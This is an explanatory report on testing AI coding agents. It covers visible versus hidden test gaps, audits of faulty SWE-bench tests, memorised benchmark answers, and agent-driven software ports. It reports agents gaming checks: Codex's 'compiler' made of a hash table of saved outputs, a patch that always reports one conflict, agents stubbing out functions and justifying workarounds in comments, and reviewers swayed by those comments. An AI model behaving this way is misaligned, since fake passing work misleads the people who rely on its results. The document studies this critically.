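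The contract is untested, because the verifiers in Sion and April's experiment worked directly from the specification. The experiment does support separate verification, because a model with a fresh context found more of the 46 planted faults than the builder's own tests did, although a few of its tests had wrong expectations. Using another provider's model as the verifier did not increase detection, which is some evidence against relying on a change of model alone.

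### How far the Microsoft result extends

The study covers one task, two agents and three runs for each combination. It shows that the problem can happen with unmodified commercial agents and an honest set of tests, but a rate of 7 in 12 is weak evidence of how often it happens elsewhere, a question the researchers leave open. User interface libraries may be especially prone to the problem because they need a separate app before anyone can test them, whereas tests can usually run a command-line program directly.

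The researchers changed several parts of the instructions between the second and third conditions, including the warning not to treat the tests as the goal. Claude bypassed the library in none of the three runs with the warning and in two of the three without it. The warning may have helped, but so may the other changes, and with three runs per condition the difference could be chance.

Adding the tests also gave the agents more than feedback. They received the original React demonstration pages, and the test command expected a running app. Both probably encouraged them to work on a demonstration, even before they had seen a test fail.

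The scores with and without the tests are not directly comparable either, because the researchers' apps tested what each library could do in the runs without the tests, while the agents' own apps could supply whatever the library lacked in the runs with them. Some of the rise from 148–189 to 221–222 reflects better work, since one run reached 222 with every audited feature in the library. Seven runs bypassed the library, and nobody installed their libraries in an independent app, so it is unknown how many of the 222 tests those libraries would have passed.

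## SpecBench: visible tests passed, hidden tests failed

The Microsoft study had no second test score for its incomplete libraries. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from researchers at the company Weco AI, gives every program two scores, one from tests the agent can run while it works and one from tests it never sees. Programs that passed almost all the visible tests often failed many of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores reward hacking, but some of it has more innocent causes.

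### Two sets of tests for one specification

SpecBench has 30 tasks in systems programming, or writing software that other programs depend on, such as compilers, databases and servers. Each task comes with a reference implementation that passes all of its tests, and the researchers measure the task's size by the length of that program. The reference implementations range from about 1,500 lines for a program that reads the data format JSON to about 110,000 for the core of an operating system.

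The agent receives a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and the visible tests. Each visible test checks one feature, while the hidden tests use several features together, as a real user would. On average, a task has 59 visible and 93 hidden tests.

A separate program runs a search around the agent. It gives the agent one version of the code to improve, runs the visible tests on the result and uses the score to guide the next step. Weco AI's *SpecBench*, the published software for the benchmark, also runs the hidden tests, but it only records the results for later analysis and never shows them to the agent. The main measure is the difference between the two scores:

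gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

One task is to build a database that runs queries in SQL, the standard language for querying tables. SELECT picks out columns, JOIN combines the rows of two tables, and GROUP BY collects rows that share a value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's database passes all 15 visible tests, five for each command. Ten hidden queries each combine all three commands. One of them joins a table of employees to a table of departments and counts the employees in each city. Only the departments table lists cities, but the agent's GROUP BY code looks for columns only in the first table, so this query fails. The visible tests didn't expose the bug because they never grouped joined tables. If the database answers four of the ten hidden queries correctly, the gap is 100 − 40 = 60 points.

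The researchers found a very similar fault in a real run. The agent had written separate code for each SQL command, and the parts did not share a record of which columns existed after a join. The program passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones.

### Larger programs and longer searches

Zhao and colleagues ran Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode about 2,000 times in total. The models included GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models, most of which now have successors. In most set-ups, scores on the visible tests were close to the maximum and hardly distinguished one agent's work from another's, while scores on the hidden tests varied widely.

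The worst gaps were in the largest tasks. Below 10,000 lines, no run had a gap of more than 21 points, while above 25,000 lines the gap reached 100. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference implementation (the paper's abstract gives 28). Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). A team can expect more very large gaps in large projects, but it cannot predict the gap in a particular program from its size.

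The search method made no consistent difference. AIDE, developed by some of the same researchers, explores several versions and continues from the one with the best visible score. Linear search improves a single version step by step. Autoresearch does the same but keeps the best version so far. Claude Code's gap was roughly 43 to 48 points with all three. Codex had its best hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, whereas OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

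Giving the agents more steps did not reliably help either. The typical gap never disappeared, and the gap in the worst runs often grew as the search continued, probably because agents use each step to fix visible failures. For example, an agent can fix one failing GROUP BY test without making its SQL commands share a list of columns, and that fix raises only the visible score.

### A compiler that memorised its tests

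The most blatant case came from the task of writing a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an established C compiler on the same machine, and saved their output. It then wrote a "compiler" that consisted of a 2,900-line table. For each program it received, this compiler calculated a hash (a short fingerprint of the source code), looked up the saved output for that hash, and produced code that printed that output.

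The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. AIDE discarded the compiler and selected the table because it compared only the visible scores.

Codex did not have to change a test to do this, so a merge gate that restores the original tests would also have accepted the table. But a team could have exposed the table without writing new tests, by adding a comment to one of the visible test programs. The comment would change the program's fingerprint, so the lookup should fail, whereas a real compiler would ignore the comment.

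### Why lists of single-feature tests fall behind

A program with n features has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of features and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible groups of three. The number of combinations therefore grows much faster than the number of features:

| Features | Single-feature tests, one each | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 40 | 40 | 780 | 9,880 |

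If a team doubles its features from 20 to 40 and also doubles its tests, it still has about four times as many pairs of features and almost nine times as many groups of three. Zhao and colleagues explain the larger gaps in larger tasks in much the same way, saying that the connections between the parts of a program multiply faster than the tests of each part.

The number of visible tests in SpecBench does not increase in proportion to program length. Tasks below 10,000 lines and tasks of 25,000 or more both have about 50 visible tests each, although their reference implementations average about 5,000 and 45,000 lines. The small tasks therefore have about one visible test for every 100 lines, and the large ones have one for every 900. Some of the growth in the gap may come from this thinner testing rather than from length itself. An experiment that increased the number of visible tests in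 proportion to the code could show how much.

The table of combinations also overstates the work, because one test can cover many combinations. A query that uses five features contains ten pairs, so covering 190 pairs takes at least 19 such queries rather than 190. Many features also have little to do with each other. But JOIN and GROUP BY may work together on one set of tables and fail on another, so a single passing query does not prove that the pair works. Automatically generated queries can try far more of these cases than a person is likely to write.

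### Is the gap reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues say that the hidden tests check only what the specification already requires. They argue that a genuine implementation should therefore pass both sets, so a positive gap between visible and hidden scores reflects an agent that gamed the visible tests. If the premise is right, the gap proves that the program does not meet its specification, but not how the agent came to write it. An honest agent that never thought of grouping joined tables would get the same scores as one that noticed the problem and ignored it.

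Part of the disagreement is over what "reward hacking" means. If it means scoring well on a measure without doing the task, it can include honest mistakes such as the invoice program's faulty refund. A team using that definition may then add protection when it needs another test.

Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits, such as the memorised compiler, were rare. Many more programs had features that did not work together or mistakes in unusual cases. The researchers also write that the agent with the 65-point SQL gap was not deliberately reward hacking.

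Hidden tests can be harder than visible ones even when they add no requirement. Suppose that each feature of a program works in 95 per cent of situations and that failures are independent. A visible test of one feature then passes 95 per cent of the time, but a hidden test that needs four features passes only 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent, of the time, a gap of about 14 points. If the agent then repairs every fault that the visible tests reveal, but only for the cases tested, the visible pass rate rises to 100 per cent and the gap grows to nearly 19 points without any attempt to cheat.

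The differences between models also suggest that inability explains more of the gap than cheating does. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found larger gaps in the weaker ones. In *ImpossibleBench*, where models could pass only by cheating, more capable models generally cheated more. If cheating caused most of the gap in SpecBench, the more capable models would probably have larger gaps. This evidence is not conclusive, since a weak model may take more shortcuts because it cannot finish the work properly.

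Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, also did worse on SpecBench's hidden tests than on its visible ones. Zhao and colleagues found that it passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Its developers had tested it with the GCC torture suite, a well-known collection of more than 900 C programs. Nobody had tuned it to SpecBench's tests, so the gap could not have come from gaming them.

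Most of its failures were among 61 hidden tests that give the compiler an invalid program, which it should reject. The compiler accepted, for example, a program that passed three numbers to a function that takes two. These tests check a part of the C language that the visible tests leave out, rather than combining features that the visible tests cover. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one would pass 238 of the 299 hidden tests, or about 80 per cent. If it also passed all the visible tests, its gap would be about 20 points.

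The researchers compare the 14.5-point gap for Claude's C Compiler with a median gap of 55 points for agents that worked on the same task with AIDE. The comparison favors Claude's C Compiler because 150 of the 299 hidden tests come from the torture suite, which its developers had used throughout development.

An earlier version of the research used the label "reward hacking" broadly, applying it to any agent that made one calculation on a graphics processor faster without speeding up the training of a whole model. By that standard, 73.8 per cent of the optimisations were reward hacking. But if a calculation takes 1 per cent of the training time, even reducing its time to zero would save only 1 per cent, so an honest improvement could easily be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between measurements.

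### Gaming, inability and too little checking

An agent may also be able to write the right program but never check whether it has. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding combined-feature tests to the visible set while keeping the hidden tests the same. In the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. The agent could evidently make the commands work together once it had tests that required this. However, the SQL task has only 11 hidden tests, so each failure lowers the hidden-test score by 9 points.

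In the C compiler task, the same change widened the gap by 25 points. The researchers think the agent struggled to satisfy more tests without breaking code that depended on the same parts. The gap barely changed on several other tasks. More visible tests seem to help when the agent has overlooked something it can do, but not when the work is too hard for it.

The gap between visible and hidden test results can't establish gaming by itself, and the best evidence is usually in the code. For example, a compiler has no honest use for a table of fingerprints and saved answers. *EvilGenie*, which also kept some test cases hidden, compared the hidden results with human review. Across Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, nine programs for clearly specified problems passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Reviewers classified four as honest mistakes, two as reward hacks and three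 as partial solutions that worked for many inputs but not in general. Each honest mistake failed only one hidden test. Another three partial solutions, all by Claude Code, passed every hidden test.

Language models that read the code did better. On the clearly specified problems, human reviewers found no errors by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 3.5. But the sample contained only 12 cases of misconduct, and the reviewers mainly checked programs that at least one detector had already flagged. The problems were also short, and in *ImpossibleBench*, monitors missed far more cheating in large projects, where teams would most want monitoring.

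A larger study with newer models counted explicit cheating separately from the gap between visible and hidden scores. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 26 long engineering tasks, from speeding up databases to designing an aircraft. On the 21 tasks where scores could be compared, the models averaged 18 points higher on the cases they received than on hidden ones. Language models then searched all 2,912 runs for attempts to get a score without doing the engineering, and people checked what they found. They counted such attempts in 38 runs (1.3 per cent), far too few to explain the gap.

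The design of the hidden cases mattered more. The gap averaged 10.6 points where the researchers drew the visible and hidden cases in the same way, and 23.8 where the hidden cases differed by design. Some of those tasks required a method that would work on new machines or in new regions. Cole and colleagues say a gap there is expected and not overfitting.

The models also seemed to underestimate the gap. When the researchers gave each model the log of its own run and asked it to predict both scores, it expected the hidden score to be only 5.5 points lower on average. An agent that knew it had fitted its work to the visible cases should have predicted a larger drop, if it answered honestly. In two tasks, the researchers told agents to check their work more, but this did not improve their hidden scores, apparently because the agents' checks resembled the cases they already had.

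Gemini 4 Argon stood out with a gap of 35 points, while the other thirteen models had gaps of 10 to 22. On two tasks that involved reconstructing machine parts, Argon ranked first on the visible parts but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones. All the models faced the same hidden parts, so difficulty alone cannot explain why Argon lost its lead. Argon also had the highest rate of cheating attempts, at 5.3 per cent. These results are fairly good evidence that Argon fits its work to the examples it receives, but not that it intends to deceive anyone.

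The number of cheating attempts depends on how a reviewer defines cheating. GPT-6.1 Sol was asked to make MicroPython, a compact version of Python, run faster. It sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs every program. A reviewer could call that gaming or poor engineering, but the hidden programs would run slowly either way.

### What the gap tells a buyer

A company buying software from an agent, or from a supplier that uses one, should look at the hidden score before the gap. The gap can be small because a program is good or because it fails everything, as SpecBench's results for C compilers show:

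| Compiler | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's table of saved answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Codex's earlier, real compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |
| A program that does not work | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The program that does not work has the smallest gap between visible and hidden test scores. Claude's C Compiler has a larger gap than Codex's real compiler but passes almost twice as many hidden tests. The gap is therefore more useful as a warning about the visible tests than as a way to rank programs. If an agent's visible score has repeatedly been 40 points too high, the buyer should not accept its next program on a visible score of 100 per cent alone.

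The buyer's next step depends on the cause of the failure. The memorised compiler contains nothing worth repairing and gives the buyer reason to inspect the agent's other work. The SQL database may need only a shared list of columns and some combined tests. If the agent still fails after receiving those tests, the buyer probably needs a better model or an experienced programmer.

Visible tests can still help choose between several attempts. In *OWE-Bench*, picking the one with the best visible score from eight attempts raised the hidden score by an average of 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain from a perfect choice. In software tasks, this method achieved only a third of the possible gain. Of 896 software attempts, 134 passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads, so a buyer choosing by visible results could easily pick one of those.

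Passing the visible tests is even weaker evidence when there are only a few of them. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other AI agents, giving the builder a written requirement and two example cases for each. The researchers then tested the finished agents on six hidden cases. Builds that scored 90 or more out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. Some builders had fitted their work to the examples, and some had written code that looked complete but did nothing when it ran. The hidden cases deliberately covered written requirements that the examples left out, so even a builder that hadn't fitted its work to the examples would probably have scored lower on them. Still, a customer who accepted a build because both examples passed would, on average, have received very little of what they had asked for.

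## What audits found wrong with the SWE-bench tests

*SpecBench* and *AgentSWE* used hidden tests to show how little the visible tests checked, but hidden tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench is a good place to study these errors because the agent has no control over the tests, so a wrong verdict must nearly always come from the tests or the task description.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

A SWE-bench agent works from the issue and the old code, and sees neither the tests nor their results. *TestJack* lists the grader's steps for a task in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger changes and more programming languages:

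1. Reset the project to the version before the fix.
2. Apply the agent's patch.
3. Replace the test file with the version from the human programmer's fix.
4. Run the selected tests and read the results.

A patch counts as a solution only if it passes every selected test, whether the test failed or passed on the old code. A single unfair test is therefore enough to reject a correct patch.

### Correct patches that fail

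OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examines whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

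At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 audited tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required an implementation detail that a correct solution did not need. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked behaviour that the description had left out. Another 5.1 per cent had other faults.

One of these tasks comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task was to make pylint's diagram tool show type hints, which are notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The human programmer's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name, although the issue never mentions the name. If an agent's code draws the diagrams correctly but calls the function something else, the test file cannot load. The invented `round_half_up` test rejected correct work for the same reason.

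One task is based on a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues in one function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI's audit found faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks it covered. That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are most likely to turn up among those. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Since o3 consistently passed them, their tests are less likely to be too strict, but they could easily be too weak.

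Even 16.4 per cent is well above Brand and Denain's estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of tasks are faulty. They inspected 40 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, found 14 faulty and extrapolated from that result. Some of the difference may be because OpenAI had more reviewers for each task, and an objection from any one of them led to a second check.

### Hidden tests that models had already seen

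SWE-bench's tests are hidden from the agent while it works, but they have been on GitHub for years, along with the fixes. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's auditors had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a new Django parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had perhaps added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

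OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, with up to 15 turns to elicit what they had memorized. Given a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the code that another fix changed. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash supplied details of the description and the corrected line of code.

GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed some, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had been trained on at least some of the tasks. It published examples but no count, so the effect on scores is unknown.

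Having memorized the original fix is especially useful when a test is too strict. A model that has memorized the name `edit_only` can pass, while an equally good programmer who has never seen the fix will probably fail. Access permissions cannot make a test secret again once it has been in the training data. The risk is lower for a company with private code, but an open-source project that publishes its acceptance tests should expect future models to have memorized them.

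### The replacement had similar faults

After the February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. In July it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their descriptions, their tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then had Codex-based agents investigate each one, and a researcher made the final decisions, labelling 200 as broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). In a separate OpenAI review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1 per cent).

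Models can pass some of the broken tasks. The best model had scored 80.3 per cent, and no model could score much above 70 if every broken task were impossible. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, while the agents chose it for only 4.1 per cent. In other tasks, a model may guess or remember the missing detail.

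The estimate comes from OpenAI's own audit of a benchmark on which it had reported its models' scores, and nobody outside the company has checked the estimate. The engineers reviewed only the tasks that a filter had flagged. The estimate could be too low if the filter missed faults in the other 445 tasks. It could also be too high, because reviewers who expect a fault are more likely to see one, although OpenAI had them form a judgement before they read the filter's analysis.

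*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) provides some separate evidence of the same problem. It reports that a corrected version of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, collects 119 tasks with publicly reported problems (16 per cent of the benchmark) and revises 102 of them, 75 because their tests were too narrow. The 16 per cent can't be used to check OpenAI's 30 per cent, because it covers only problems that somebody had reported.

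Both kinds of error arose because the programmers who wrote these tests wanted to check one particular change that they already knew. They had no reason to avoid relying on the name of their own function, or to guard against incomplete fixes that someone else might write.

### An incomplete patch that passes

In one SWE-bench Pro task, a coding agent must change Navidrome, a music server written in Go, to keep track of the image files that belong to each album so that apps can show alternative covers. The task description explicitly requires a new database column for the file paths and a full rescan of the music collection.

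GPT-5.6 Sol's patch found the images and added a field for their paths to Navidrome's album record, but it didn't create the database column needed to store them. The patch passed because the grader ran only one test, which checks that a scan of one folder finds `cover.jpg`. Navidrome's existing database tests fail with an error about the missing column, but the benchmark doesn't include those tests.

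The study *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) recommends running all of a project's tests by default and excluding only those that don't test behaviour, such as checks of code style. That would have caught the Navidrome fault. But it wouldn't catch every wrong patch, because the study also found some that passed every test the developers had written.

A second SWE-bench Pro example looks more like reward hacking. The task was to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, move readers' notes from one book record to another without deleting any that conflicted, and report how many conflicts it found. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch always reported one conflict. The only relevant test has one conflict, so the patch passed. With two conflicts, it would report the wrong number, and it would also fail to move the notes that had no conflict.

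The agent had not seen the test, and the description's example mentions "one failure", so the constant may come from misreading the description. *TestJack* makes no claim about intent.

### Recounting the passes

Several groups have written stronger tests and applied them to patches that had already passed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 wrote extra tests for each issue, then plausible patches that passed the original tests but contained a subtle fault. It also wrote variants that should work as well as the human fix, and three models voted on whether each patch was faulty or equivalent to that fix. GPT-5 then added a test to reject each faulty patch that still passed, and loosened any test that an equivalent patch failed.

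The stronger tests rejected 19.8 per cent (2,184 of 11,041) of the previously successful patches from 30 leading systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, and it dropped to fifth place.

Some of the new tests had the opposite fault of being too strict. The researchers inspected them by hand, found that tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the human fix, and corrected them before the final count. If they had excluded those tasks instead, the tests would have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2 per cent.

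Other rejections are debatable. One Django issue asked for a new way of passing the database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, and 25 patches failed a new test because they did not convert a numeric password to text. These patches would cause an error for anyone with a numeric password, but the issue did not ask for numeric passwords to work.

*TestJack* tries to avoid such disputes by starting from the task description. For each passing patch, an agent running GPT-5.5 lists the requirements, looks for one the patch may violate and writes a test for it. The test must pass on the reference solution and fail on the patch. A reviewing agent, instructed not to infer requirements from the reference solution, then rejects any test of behaviour the description does not require. Both agents use the same model, so they may misread the description in the same way, but anyone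 can rerun the tests.

| Benchmark | Runs | Original score | Score after *TestJack* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 85 | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 79 | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| All | 8,862 | 50.6% | 33.2% |

*TestJack* rejected 34.4 per cent of the passing runs overall. Most of them came from DeepSWE, so this figure is a poor guide to SWE-bench Verified, where *TestJack* rejected only 7.6 per cent. DeepSWE's creators wrote its tasks from scratch, with tests intended to accept any correct implementation, yet 43.5 per cent of its passing runs still violated a requirement. OpenAI hopes that experienced developers will build better benchmarks from scratch, but writing new tasks and tests is evidently not enough by itself.

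The gap between 7.6 and 19.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified has at least two possible causes. *TestJack* examined runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, while Yu and colleagues examined older systems. The standards for rejecting a patch also differ. On the other three benchmarks in the table, *TestJack*'s full audit agreed with only about half of the rejections by SWE-ABS's tests. That comparison comes from the makers of a competing tool, but it suggests that the 19.8 per cent includes some acceptable patches.

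Percentages in these studies are easy to misread because they have different denominators. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that 15.7 per cent of passing patches were wrong, a figure close to Yu and colleagues', but it counted only 584 patches for 26 tasks whose tests it had already found to be weak. When Yu and colleagues applied *UTBoost*'s tests to all 11,041 of their patches, the tests rejected 105, or about 1 per cent.

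These recounts also re-examine only patches that passed, so they can only lower the score. A correct patch that the original tests rejected still counts as a failure. The fair score on SWE-bench Pro could therefore be above or below 36.4 per cent.

### Why METR found so few false rejections

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. In a side check, METR asked project maintainers to review 31 patches that the SWE-bench Verified grader had rejected. The patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one of those issues (3.7 per cent).

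Differences in how the two groups chose their samples explain most of the conflict. OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed, so it was likely to find many unfair tests. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check. Its study included models as old as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which failed many tasks because they were too hard for it.

The two groups also asked different questions. OpenAI's reviewers looked for tests that would reject some correct solution, whether or not an agent had written one. METR's maintainers decided whether they would merge a particular patch. Suppose an agent's pylint patch uses the wrong function name and draws the diagrams badly. OpenAI would count the task as faulty, but METR would count the tests' rejection of the patch as correct.

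METR's result is also very uncertain. If the 27 issues were a random sample, a rate of 1 in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19 per cent. METR says it did not set out to choose the patches at random, and they came from only three of the benchmark's twelve projects. The check reasonably supports METR's assumption that false rejections did not distort its main result much, but it provides little evidence about the tasks that OpenAI audited.

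### Testing a suite with good and bad solutions

Teams that use agents have the same problem on a smaller scale. They can easily blame the agent for a failed patch when the test is at fault. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a benchmark whose creators found 28 faults in their own verifiers. Of these, 24 caused the verifiers to reject correct work, and two caused them to accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the creators had first blamed the model.

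A team can look for such faults by running its tests on solutions it already knows to be good or bad. The good solutions should include several different approaches, preferably by people or agents who have not seen the tests. The bad ones should include the unchanged program, incomplete fixes and the simplest cheat the team can think of.

Suppose the invoice company has two tests. One expects 39 cents of tax on three lines of €2.50, and the other calls `round_half_up` with 12.5 cents and expects 13. After the audit, the company replaces the second test with one that refunds the same three lines and expects −39 cents of tax.

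| Solution | Correct verdict | Original tests | Revised tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds halves away from zero, in `round_half_up` | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Applies the same rule with Python's decimal library, under another name | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Adds half a cent and rounds down, in `round_half_up` | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
| Returns 39 for every invoice and −39 for every refund | Fail | Fail | **Pass** |
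| Unchanged program | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The wrong verdicts are in bold. The original tests had one fault of each kind. The revision corrected both but passed a program that returns fixed answers. The old `round_half_up` test had rejected that program only because it had no function of that name. A third test, with one line of €2.90 and 15 cents of tax, would catch it. The company should therefore rerun the whole collection whenever it changes a test.

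Running only the reference solution would have revealed none of this, because it passes both versions of the suite. Running it first is still useful, since a failure points to a faulty test or a badly configured machine. The expected results should come from the written criteria, because if the company copies them from the reference solution's output, any mistake in that solution becomes part of the test.

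*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) gives a useful rule for new tests. The researchers turned examples of wrong behaviour into tests, but kept a test only if the reference patch and every other patch not labelled as wrongly accepted passed it. The rule depends on accurate labels, and these came from models. When two of the researchers independently checked 15 patches labelled as wrong, one agreed with 10 of the labels and the other with 12. For a small suite, a person should probably check every label.

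Invented bad solutions cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of, so a team should also add real bad solutions as agents produce them. In *TestJack*, tests written from the task alone caught 13.4 per cent of the faulty runs that the full audit had found on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. The share rose to 72.4 per cent when the researchers also audited up to three actual submissions per task and reused the resulting tests on the others. This cost about 15 per cent as much as the full audit.

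However, the full audit supported only about half of the rejections made this way. The unsupported ones often came from ambiguous task descriptions. In one task, for a text display that can follow new entries, all 30 submissions failed a new test of a setting called `is_following_end`. The description never said what the setting should report when automatic scrolling was off. All 30 agents made the same assumption, which differed from that of the reference solution's author. One more sentence and an example would have made the meaning clear. When good solutions all fail the same test, the team should check the request before blaming the agents.

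## Fresh test cases in rewrites of existing software

All 30 submissions failed the test of `is_following_end` because nobody had written down the right answer. Teams that rewrite an existing program have less of this problem because they can run the old program on any input and see its output. The old program serves as the reference implementation, a trusted program whose behaviour defines the right answer, so a computer can generate new test cases for as long as the team is willing to run them.

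### Bun's port from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs their libraries and runs their tests. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, had coding agents translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner says he hoped to end a steady stream of memory faults, many of which Rust's compiler detects. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5.

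Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. They translated each of the 1,448 Zig files as literally as possible, fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through the failing tests. For each change, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another applied their corrections.

Bun's existing test suite was the standard for judging when the port was ready. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could run against either version. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. The agents received the errors from each failing test and changed the code until the whole suite passed on three operating systems, each with two types of processor. Before merging the port, Sumner read much of the new code next to the old, confirmed by hand that the tests were not being skipped, and tried some commands.

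Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but he doesn't say whether the agents could edit them, for example by changing an expected value. One test checked that Bun returned an error when given a settings file with 25,000 nested levels. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. Somebody had to change either the test or the program before the suite could pass, and Sumner doesn't say which. Changing the test would have been reasonable, but a person should approve that kind of change separately.

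The agents took shortcuts before the tests could run. When Sumner told them to make every part of the program compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says the behaviour stopped within hours.

### What Bun's tests missed

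By July, the team knew of 19 regressions, faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. A literal translation is easier to review in most respects, but it makes this kind of mistake harder to see. Sumner describes four of the regressions, and a comparison of the two versions on new inputs could have caught each of them under the right conditions:

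| Mistake in the Rust version | What users saw | What a comparison would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rust removed a necessary function call from release builds | Live reloading failed in some React projects | A release build, with files changing while the server ran |
| A text conversion could not handle an odd number of bytes | A crash on some files in UTF-16, a text encoding | UTF-16 files with a stray last byte |
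| A temporary value stayed in the code | A crash in projects with more than 270,272 stored file names | A very large project |
| Bun processed colour codes too late | "oxfmtr" instead of "oxfmt" on the screen | Output to a simulated terminal |

The old version was still available to run, but Sumner describes no such comparison before the merge. After the merge, the team began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and settings files. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, mainly to find crashes. Bun's fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and varies them. After 100 billion runs, it had led to about 15 pull requests. Sumner does not say how many of the faults behind them came from the port and how many were already in the Zig code.

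Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, and according to Sumner, barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) independently supports the claim that the Rust version is in use, having found the number of an unreleased Bun version and the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. Such wide use is good evidence that common functions work, but much weaker evidence about inputs that few users produce.

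### A game rebuilt before anyone had defined "correct"

Maurice Heumann's team had no test suite when it began rewriting the 2009 game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* in 2026. The project used decompilation, which means reconstructing source code from a finished program. Three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. According to IT之家's *3 个月、超 5000 亿词元*, a Chinese news report on the project, the agents completed about 80 per cent of the functions in the first month, and the game started, showed its menu and loaded maps.

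Much of the code was still wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that the agents had invented some logic, left out other logic and used the wrong data types. The reviewing agent did not stop them because it had no objective criteria. Heumann says it was also swayed by the comments in which the other agents justified their changes, and the team eventually removed all comments from the source. Trying to fix the first month's code took longer than starting again would have.

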